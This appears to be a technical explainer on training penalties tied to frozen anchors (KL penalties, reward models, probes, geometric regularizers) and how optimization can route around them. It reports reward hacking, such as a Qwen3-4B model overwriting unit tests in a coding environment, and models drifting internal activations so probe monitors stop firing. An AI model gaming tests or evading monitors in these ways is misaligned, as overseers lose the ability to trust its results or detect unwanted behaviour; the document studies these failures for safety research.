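# When a training penalty anchored to a frozen model resists optimization pressure

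## Frozen and trained parts, and what it means to route around a penalty

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using worked examples, human preferences, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Much of post-training consists of scoring the model's output and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine that output, to raise the scores. Scores can rise for bad reasons, so developers usually add a penalty that restrains the model. They often compute the penalty from something that training doesn't change: a saved copy of the model, a separate scoring model, a small classifier, or stored measurements of how the model previously represented certain texts. Such a component is called frozen, and a frozen component used to restrain the model is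 called an anchor.

An anchor provides a fixed standard for the model during training. Because the standard stays fixed while the model changes, training can sometimes lower the penalty without stopping the behaviour it is meant to penalize. Researchers disagree about when this happens and what to do about it.

### The common objective

Most of these methods fit one form:

> maximize (proxy reward) − β × (penalty)

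The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The true reward is what the designers want, which the proxy only approximates. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment where the two differ. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, earns 3.0 points when its program passes the tests and 0.5 when the code compiles. Its program can also overwrite the tests and collect the points without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

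The number β (beta) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", which means that the penalty discourages this movement but does not forbid it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) writes the same trade-off as a task loss plus a weighted term for violating a requirement, and notes that a finite weight need not enforce the requirement exactly. If violating the requirement increases the reward enough, the best available model will still violate it.

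In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution. For each prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

The best-known use of the objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions by example. They then collect human judgements of which of two responses is better and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number. In the standard version, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other, so a lead of 2 points means about 88%. In the last step, the policy writes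 responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and had to extrapolate from them to whatever the policy might write. According to Lambert, even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the trained model is.

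The usual penalty in RLHF is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of the training stage:

> KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all responses y

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. A policy that gives each response 0.5 has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A policy that gives A 0.1 and B 0.9 has a divergence of about 1.76.

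If B now earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0, a policy that stays at the reference probabilities scores 0.1 on average and incurs no penalty. With β at 0.1, the even split scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and the reversed odds score 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, so the larger move does best. With β at 1, the even split scores −0.01 and the reversed odds −0.86, both worse than not moving. (The best policy with β at 1 gives B a probability of about 0.23, by a formula that reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward.) This arithmetic is the same whether B is a better answer or an exploit, because the KL penalty measures only how far the probabilities have moved.

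The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. With the reference model first, the even split has a divergence of 0.37 instead of 0.51. RLHF puts the policy first, so the penalty is large when the policy gives a lot of probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Lambert explains that in practice developers estimate the divergence from text the policy has just generated.

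### Probes and gradients

A reward model reads text. Other anchors read the inside of the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or fragment into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as dishonesty, from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

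> z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and b the constant. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026), a positive z indicates the unwanted property.

Such probes can be accurate despite their simplicity. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments written by models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and passed 90% on the versions trained for reasoning. A linear probe reads only one direction in the activations, but the experiments found from 20 to nearly 100 directions that carry information about deception, depending on the model.

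*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to a diagnostic technique for finding out what a frozen model's internal states contain. Researchers only later used them as safety monitors. Using a probe's score as a training penalty demands more of the probe, because the model it reads may now change in response to it.

Those changes follow the gradient. The gradient of an objective has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each training step computes the gradient again and moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises the objective.

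Fel and colleagues mathematically separate two ways a probe penalty can fall. The policy may become less likely to write text that scores high on the probe, or its weights may shift so that the same text produces different activations and a lower score. Training pushes the weights toward both changes when the score is attached, meaning that the gradient flows back through it into the policy. Detaching the score blocks that flow and removes the direct pressure on the activations, but any update to the weights may still alter the activations.

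### Four kinds of anchor

The geometric regularizer is a less familiar anchor than the reference model, the reward model or the probe. It penalizes changes in how a model's weights or activations sit relative to directions or distances fixed by frozen weights. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) uses one designed to stop a model from losing old abilities while it learns a new task. The method runs the frozen base model once over 32 fixed text sequences and stores its final activations as a table of numbers, Z₀. At every training step, it runs the current model over the same sequences to get a second table, Zₜ, and adds λ(1 − Ω) to the loss. The weight λ plays the same role as β. Ω measures how well the two tables line up, much as a cosine measures how well two arrows line up, and it equals 1 when they match.

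| Anchor | What is frozen | What it reads | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to a reference model | A copy of the model, usually from the start of the stage | The probabilities that the policy and the copy give to the same text | Any behaviour that earns more reward than the shift in probability costs; behaviour on prompts outside the penalty's reach |
| Frozen reward model or judge | The scorer's weights and, for a judge, its instructions | Finished text | The text, including features that the scorer overrates |
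| Fixed probe | The probe's weights and its threshold | The activations of some model as it processes the text | The text; also the activations for a given text, if the probe reads the policy itself |
| Geometric regularizer | Activations or weights of the starting model | The current model's activations or weights, compared with the frozen ones | Whatever the comparison leaves out, such as the overall size of the activations or their arrangement on other texts |

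A judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. Wong and colleagues used a much larger Qwen model in this role. They gave it a description of the coding environment and of reward hacking in general, without mentioning the loophole, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. Reward models and judges often supply the reward itself, but a penalty is only a negative reward, so their errors matter in the same way in both cases. A scorer is any reward model, judge or probe whose output enters the training signal.

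The entry for probes depends on which model the probe reads, here called the reader. The reader can be the policy, whose weights are changing, or a separate frozen copy that processes the policy's text. Two systems with identical frozen probes can therefore differ greatly in what training can change. Anchors can also be combined, as in the monitored runs in the coding environment, which used a KL penalty as well as a probe or a judge.

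### Routing around a penalty

An eye chart is a fixed test, so a patient who remembers the letters can score better without seeing any better. The clinical guide *How to measure distance visual acuity* notes that some examiners test the worse eye first, because letters remembered from that test could make the second eye's sight appear better than it is.

Routing around a penalty means lowering it without changing behaviour in the way its designers intended. Detecting this requires measuring both the penalty and the behaviour itself. Wong and colleagues could do so because they had ground-truth labels for which programs exploited the loophole. When the penalty falls, it has worked if the exploits stop, but training has routed around it if they continue.

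In an ordinary failure to learn, the penalty stays high because β is too small, the run is too short, or the reward for the unwanted behaviour is too large. In the two-response example with β at 0.1, the policy moves most of its probability to B and incurs a penalty of 0.18. The penalty measures the move correctly, but the developers gave it too little weight, which they can see from the training record. When training has routed around the penalty, the record doesn't show this warning.

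Over-optimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. According to Lambert, an overfitted model performs differently on old and new data for the same task, whereas an over-optimized model does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. More data of the same kind would therefore not reveal the problem.

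Almost any penalty leaves some room for routing around it, because many different models satisfy it. Libon and colleagues use a penalty that is zero whenever z is −1 or lower. For a single linear probe, all activations on one side of a flat boundary meet that condition. Both honest answers and dishonest ones whose activations have moved may fall on that side. A model can also satisfy a monitor by no longer doing anything useful, which is why Wong and colleagues counted a run as a failure if its rate of correct programs dropped below half that of the original model.

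A model can route around a penalty without intending to deceive its trainers, which is why Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" to "obfuscation". The gradient follows whatever path keeps lowering the loss, and sometimes that path goes around the constraint. Fel and colleagues also warn that neither a lower penalty nor a probe that has stopped firing shows that the behaviour has gone.

### Three questions to ask of any anchor

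A frozen reward model takes text as input, so the policy can change the score only by writing different text. A frozen probe on the policy's own activations takes as input numbers that the trained weights produce, and training can change those numbers while the text stays the same. Researchers call this change representation drift. Wong and colleagues measure it by giving the same text to the trained and original models and comparing the probe's two scores.

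A frozen scorer's accuracy before training is only part of what developers need to know about it. They also need to know how its errors behave under search, because every scorer makes mistakes and reinforcement learning works as a search through possible responses. A single run in the coding environment produces 256 responses at each of 400 steps, more than 100,000 in all, and strengthens whatever scores well. Random mistakes give training no consistent pattern to reinforce. But if the scorer consistently gives high scores to programs that come with confident explanations, for example, the model can make a habit of writing such explanations.

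The inputs used to compute the penalty differ between methods. RLHF normally measures KL divergence on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Libon and colleagues compute their penalty on a fixed pool of harmless instruction-following exchanges, and Lin and Sun use their 32 stored sequences. A model can change a great deal on other inputs without affecting the penalty, unless the change also alters its behavior on the inputs being measured.

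Researchers who work on these problems hold five main views about how to anchor a penalty, or whether to use one at all.

- Keep the policy close to a frozen reference model, usually with the KL penalty that Lambert finds in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, so that a flawed reward can move it only so far.
- Tie the model's internal geometry to frozen weights, as Lin and Sun do, so that the structure behind its existing abilities stays in place.
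- Update the scorer as the model changes, which is the approach of Libon and colleagues, who refit their probes after every training step.
- Freeze both the scorer and the model it reads, as Fel and colleagues do in their work on harmful responses, so that the policy can lower its score only by writing different text.
- Keep oversight probes out of training and save them for inspection, a position that rests on a 2022 warning by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

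## Staying close to a frozen reference model

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses written by the reference model or a closely related model, so its scores are most reliable on similar text. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy writing text that the reference model might also have written. Developers then don't have to know what mistakes the reward model makes, as long as those mistakes are rare on the reference model's own output.

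KL divergence suits this purpose better than some other measures of distance. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy with a finite divergence from the reference model can never write a response that the reference model gives zero probability. They contrast this with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on that distance would let a policy use an exploit 1% of the time even if the reference model never used it. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the proxy reward become more likely, however trustworthy the reference model is.

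### The best policy under the penalty

The earlier two-response example used a formula for the best policy, which takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, the objective is

> J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by an exponential of the reward, and rescale:

> π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

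Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

> J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this result as a case of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. Developers can set a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it with a weight β. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that the best policy then has the same form, with β replaced by a multiplier that depends on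 the limit.

Under this formula, the odds between two responses change only if their rewards differ. If ten answers to a question earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. The penalty therefore preserves much of the reference model's behavior that the reward doesn't specify.

The formula can also be used to calculate how often the best policy uses a rare exploit. Suppose the reference model writes a certain exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and uses it about 2% of the time. To reach even odds, the exploit would need a reward advantage of 13.8β, or about 1.4, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. An exploit a thousand times rarer would need an advantage of 20.7β, so the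 protection from rarity grows only with its logarithm.

### What a KL budget guarantees

Suppose training ends with a policy whose divergence from the reference model, computed with natural logarithms, is D nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can have moved. If the quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average under the policy differs from its average under the reference model by at most √(D/2).

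This holds for every such quantity, including ones no one thought to measure, such as the share of answers with a dangerous medical error. At 0.02 nats, no such share can have moved by more than 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, which allows any change.

For rare outcomes the divergence gives a tighter limit. Raising an outcome's probability from q to p requires a divergence of at least

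> p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half takes about 6.2 nats. The first term is 0.5 × ln(500,000), or 6.56, and the second is 0.5 × ln(0.5), or −0.35. A policy with a budget of 2 nats cannot make this change, whatever the reward, but it can raise the same response to 1%, which takes only 0.08 nats.

Rewards are often unbounded, since a typical reward model ends in a layer that can output any number. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, covers this case with an assumption about tails, meaning how quickly extreme rewards become rare. If the rewards of the reference model's responses have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

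> gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2D)

The bound follows from the derivation above. No policy's objective can exceed β ln Z, and for rewards with such tails β ln Z is at most the reference model's average reward plus σ²/(2β). The gain is therefore at most βD + σ²/(2β) for every β, and minimizing this over β gives σ√(2D). With a divergence of 2 nats, the average reward can rise by at most two standard deviations, and with 8 nats by at most four. Mroueh stresses that no training algorithm can beat this limit, because it depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference model. The same inequality also limits losses, so if the true reward has thin tails too, a policy with a small divergence cannot have lost much of it, even if the proxy was badly wrong.

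Best-of-n sampling gives a feel for these units. Instead of training a policy, developers draw n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. If no two responses tie, the rank of a random response, as a fraction u between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed, and the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from the reference model is

> ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

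That comes to 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 1.8 for the best of 16, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000 attempts. Mroueh shows that the formula, which earlier work often treated as exact, is exact when rewards vary continuously and each response has its own reward, and is otherwise an upper bound. In practice, best-of-n gives trade-offs between win rate and divergence that match or beat those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

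### Errors with heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They consider errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policy can then reach any given average proxy reward, however high, with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

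Suppose the chance of an error above t is t⁻² under the reference model. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. Consider a policy that produces such errors once in a thousand responses and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, while its divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a billion once in a million responses achieves the same gain with a divergence below 0.00003 nats.

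With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, this trick stops working. To produce errors above a million once in a thousand responses, a policy would need a divergence of about 1,000 nats. Even the most efficient way to raise average reward by 1,000 takes more than 990 nats. Each unit of reward therefore requires roughly one nat of divergence, so when β is above 1, the penalty outweighs the gain.

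If the reward r has a heavy tail under the reference model, then Z, the average of exp(r/β) over that model's responses, is infinite for every penalty weight β. No best policy exists, and the objective can rise without limit. A hard cap on the divergence doesn't prevent this, because a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward at any divergence above zero.

The harm in this example is that training produces an enormous score and no improvement, which differs from what the paper's title might suggest. The policy behaves like the reference model in 999 of 1,000 responses, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other kinds of policy can score well, and that the course of training decides which kind a run finds. When divergence is capped, though, they expect true reward to end up near the reference model's level, because once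 the average proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by giving up some quality to free up divergence for more severe errors.

Whether any of this threatens real training depends on the tails of the reward distributions that real reward models produce. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model. The rewards looked roughly like a bell curve, except that the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using that string in 1% of responses would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average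 reward by only about 0.02.

Developers can also bound the reward by squashing or clipping it. A bounded reward has no heavy tail, so the theorem no longer applies. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can introduce a different error when the true goal has extreme values. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

These replies remove the most extreme failure and leave an ordinary one in place. Kwa and colleagues do prove that with light tails the true reward grows without limit as β shrinks, but only if the error is independent of the true reward, which they doubt holds in practice. One of their examples has true reward spread on a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Responses between −1 and 1 get random errors with standard deviation 2, and all others get none. The errors average zero at every level of quality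 and have light tails. Yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with lucky errors, so selecting harder on the score never raises true reward much above 1. (How far measured reward models fall short in this way is a matter for the section on fixed scorers.)

### A reference model that only imitates

Developers may trust the people whose text the frozen model learned from, but the penalty keeps the policy close to the model. Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference between the model and those people matters more as optimization gets stronger.

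Training a model to predict text from trusted people makes KL(trusted ‖ model) small, but it does little to make the model rule out things those people would never do. Suppose they never take some action, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1% but otherwise matches them. KL(trusted ‖ model) is then only about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has a KL penalty of zero, yet KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people it imitates.

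Cohen and colleagues then give a reason to expect the imitator's errors to favour bad policies. They study an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Any hypothesis can be modified so that people behave as before until some event that has never happened, and maximize the proxy reward from then on. The modified version makes the same predictions about all past data, so its only disadvantage is a lower starting weight, due to its longer description. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, and a policy that makes the switch has a divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats over its entire lifetime.

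More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, the open-weight Mixtral-8x7B. A policy built on it wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The network's design kept the divergence over each 256-token conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats. The student's replies were often negative, while an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5.

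With 20 nats of divergence, the policy learned to make the teacher say nothing. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, when the unmodified model still assigned low probability to silence. After several empty turns, the unmodified model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teacher to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

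A budget of 10 nats would be enough to copy any behaviour found in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They argue that the model assigns such behaviour too high a probability because it is simple. They also found that silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who track only the average divergence per token could miss this.

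The experiment supports part of the argument. The penalty failed to prevent silence, which is a simple behavior, but the theorem needs behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from an ideal reasoner, and the resulting teacher was rude rather than dangerous. A defender of the penalty can add that 10 to 20 nats is a large budget, since 6.2 nats are enough to give a one-in-a-million response a 50% chance. A budget of 1 nat would have left little room for silence, but also little for learning.

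Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to keep the KL penalty but change the reference. The new reference is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of the hypotheses is true, every policy within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people. The guarantee assumes that people are available to help, and no one yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

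### Stronger penalties

Other repairs keep the reference model and change the measure of distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it grows far faster for responses that the reference model rarely writes. For a response that starts at one in a million:

| New probability | Ratio to the old one | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
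|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) combines the two divergences in one penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the maximum factor is roughly 10 instead of 22,000, and the exploit from the earlier example ends up with a probability of about one in 100,000 instead of 2%.

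Their method is a one-line change to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They prove that the trained policy competes with any policy whose typical responses the reference model covers well. The amount of data needed depends on how well the reference model covers that one policy. Methods with only a KL penalty need enough data to cover every candidate policy.

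The proof assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference model and that people's choices follow the standard formula linking rewards to preferences. It also assumes bounded rewards and a model flexible enough to represent the best policy. The ideal β depends on quantities that developers don't know.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same divergence from another direction. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ on the reference model's behaviour, and prove that

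> true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Each gain is in standard deviations of its reward under the reference model, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. With a correlation ρ of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. A proxy gain below 0.6 would not guarantee any true gain. To use the bound, developers need to estimate ρ, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

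Laidlaw and colleagues also use the divergence to compare occupancy measures, which are the distributions of situations and actions that policies encounter over time. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy action by action. Comparing occupancy measures still detects the difference, because the patients' blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

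In that simulation, training with the best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. Training with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward itself. Training without any penalty gave −599,000. To use the occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate the divergence, because no formula gives it directly.

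For a chatbot that writes a single response, the occupancy measure is the same as the distribution of responses, so only the choice of divergence matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this case using a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training with a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94, while training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Adding a KL penalty therefore made far more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. They expect occupancy to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where early actions shape later situations.

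A third repair caps the ratio directly. A quantilizer, which Cohen and colleagues list as a close relative of KL regularization, chooses at random among the top fraction of the reference model's responses, ranked by reward. If it uses the top 1%, no response becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. The one-in-a-million exploit stays at or below one in 10,000, and the average of any harm that is never negative can grow at most a hundredfold. Best-of-n sampling also caps the ratio, at n. The argument assumes that the reference model's own rate of harm is low enough to remain acceptable when multiplied by the cap. The cap also limits good responses, so a correct proof that the reference model finds once in 10,000 attempts can appear at most 1% of the time.

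The repairs differ in how they handle heavy tails. A KL limit controls the average error only if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. A chi-squared limit needs only a finite variance, and a cap on the ratio needs only a finite average. In the earlier example, the policy that gained 1,000 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A tail of t⁻² is borderline because its variance is infinite, and for somewhat heavier tails the chi-squared divergence of such policies also shrinks toward zero. None of the three repairs resolves the objection about imitation. If the reference model gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.1% when it should be zero, a hundredfold cap still allows 10%.

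### The penalty in current training

The KL penalty remains common in RLHF. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a trend toward dropping it for tasks that a rule can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. They cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open-weight models from 2025, and explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

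The theory above fits this choice. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that a learned scorer can judge reliably, but a program that checks the final answer against the correct one is equally reliable on any text. Reasoning training also aims to make rare successes common, which requires a large divergence from the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) trained models on competition mathematics with several values of β, and the smaller values gave higher scores.

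Rules can have loopholes too, as the overwritten tests in Wong and colleagues' coding environment illustrate. Ackermann and colleagues found that training on rule-based mathematics rewards can put too much weight on the required format, and they warn that dropping the penalty is riskier with reward models and judges. They propose penalizing the size of the gradient instead, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. In their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty. Their theoretical argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, and it doesn't cover broad regions where the reward is wrong. (Some developers instead keep the KL penalty and periodically replace the reference model, a practice that belongs with methods that update the anchor.)

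The penalty can also stabilize training in ways unrelated to reward errors. Large training runs often generate text with a slightly outdated copy of the policy to save time. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could stabilize such runs when they were otherwise unstable.

Many runs that nominally include the penalty don't apply it correctly. There are several formulas for estimating the divergence from sampled text. The simplest, K1, is ln(π/π_ref) for each sampled token. Another, K3, adds π_ref/π − 1, which averages zero and reduces noise. Both give the right divergence on average, but that doesn't guarantee the right gradient, which is what training needs.

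*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains the problem. When the weights change, the average of ln(π/π_ref) can change both because each response's ratio changes and because the policy writes each response more or less often. Software that adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it captures only the first effect. For K1, that effect averages exactly zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so their increases and decreases cancel. The KL penalty still appears in the logs, but it adds only noise to the updates.

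Putting K3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference model, but its average gradient for a single response is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two models in the intended divergence. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, uses K3 this way. Tang and Munos found little difference between this method and a correct gradient while the policy stayed close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model that it started far from, K3 in the loss barely reduced the intended divergence, while a correct gradient reduced it steadily.

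The reversal matters most for rare exploits. The reversed divergence is large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference model often writes, but it barely depends on how rare the responses that replace them were under the reference model. For the earlier one-in-a-million exploit, with a reward of 1 and β at 0.1, Tang and Munos's formula for the reversed penalty implies that the best policy uses the exploit about 90% of the time, compared with 2% under the intended penalty. A real run might never sample so rare a response and so never learn it, but if it does sample the exploit, the reversed penalty does little to stop the policy from learning it.

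Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting K1 from the reward, where the training algorithm treats it like any other score and accounts for changes in frequency. Shah and colleagues tried all four combinations:

| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
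| K3 | Loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward did better. For Qwen2.5-7B with β at 0.05, its scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 16% and 4% higher.

A similar failure appeared in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), a run with K1 in the loss drifted without restraint, and its estimated divergence fell below zero, which is impossible for a true divergence. *What Broke & Why*, a collection of practical lessons from November 2026, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still has the faulty gradient. It advises developers to put the penalty in the reward until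 libraries include a fix, and to record the estimator and its placement for every run.

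## Tying internal geometry to frozen weights

A KL penalty compares models by the probabilities they give to text, but two models can give similar probabilities while computing them in very different ways. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small language models with a penalty that pushed every layer's activations toward the directions the model uses for its final prediction. The models that trained successfully scored about as well as ordinary ones on three standard language measures, even though the first half of the network used about 14 effective dimensions instead of about 25.

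Advocates of geometric anchors conclude that a penalty should constrain the model's internal structure directly. A model uses the same features for many tasks, so preserving them on a few texts may also protect abilities not needed for those texts.

Activations also carry more information per text than scores do. Lin and Sun ranked compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, by how much the compression had changed their loss on 512 text sequences per benchmark. With only eight sequences, a comparison of activations gave a ranking that correlated at 0.93 with the full one. The change in loss on the same eight sequences correlated at 0.80, and it needed 128 sequences to catch up. Lin and Sun suggest a plausible reason, which is that each token supplies 4,096 activations but only one loss value. (A KL penalty uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it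 would discard less than the loss does.)

### Anchoring the weights

The simplest geometric anchors hold the weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended a penalty called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

> penalty = (α/2) · Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Here wᵢ is a weight's current value, wᵢ⁰ is its pretrained value, and α is the strength of the penalty. Weight decay, the usual alternative, pulls weights toward zero and therefore away from the pretrained model. On image-recognition tasks, all the penalties that Li and colleagues anchored to the pretrained weights performed slightly better than weight decay.

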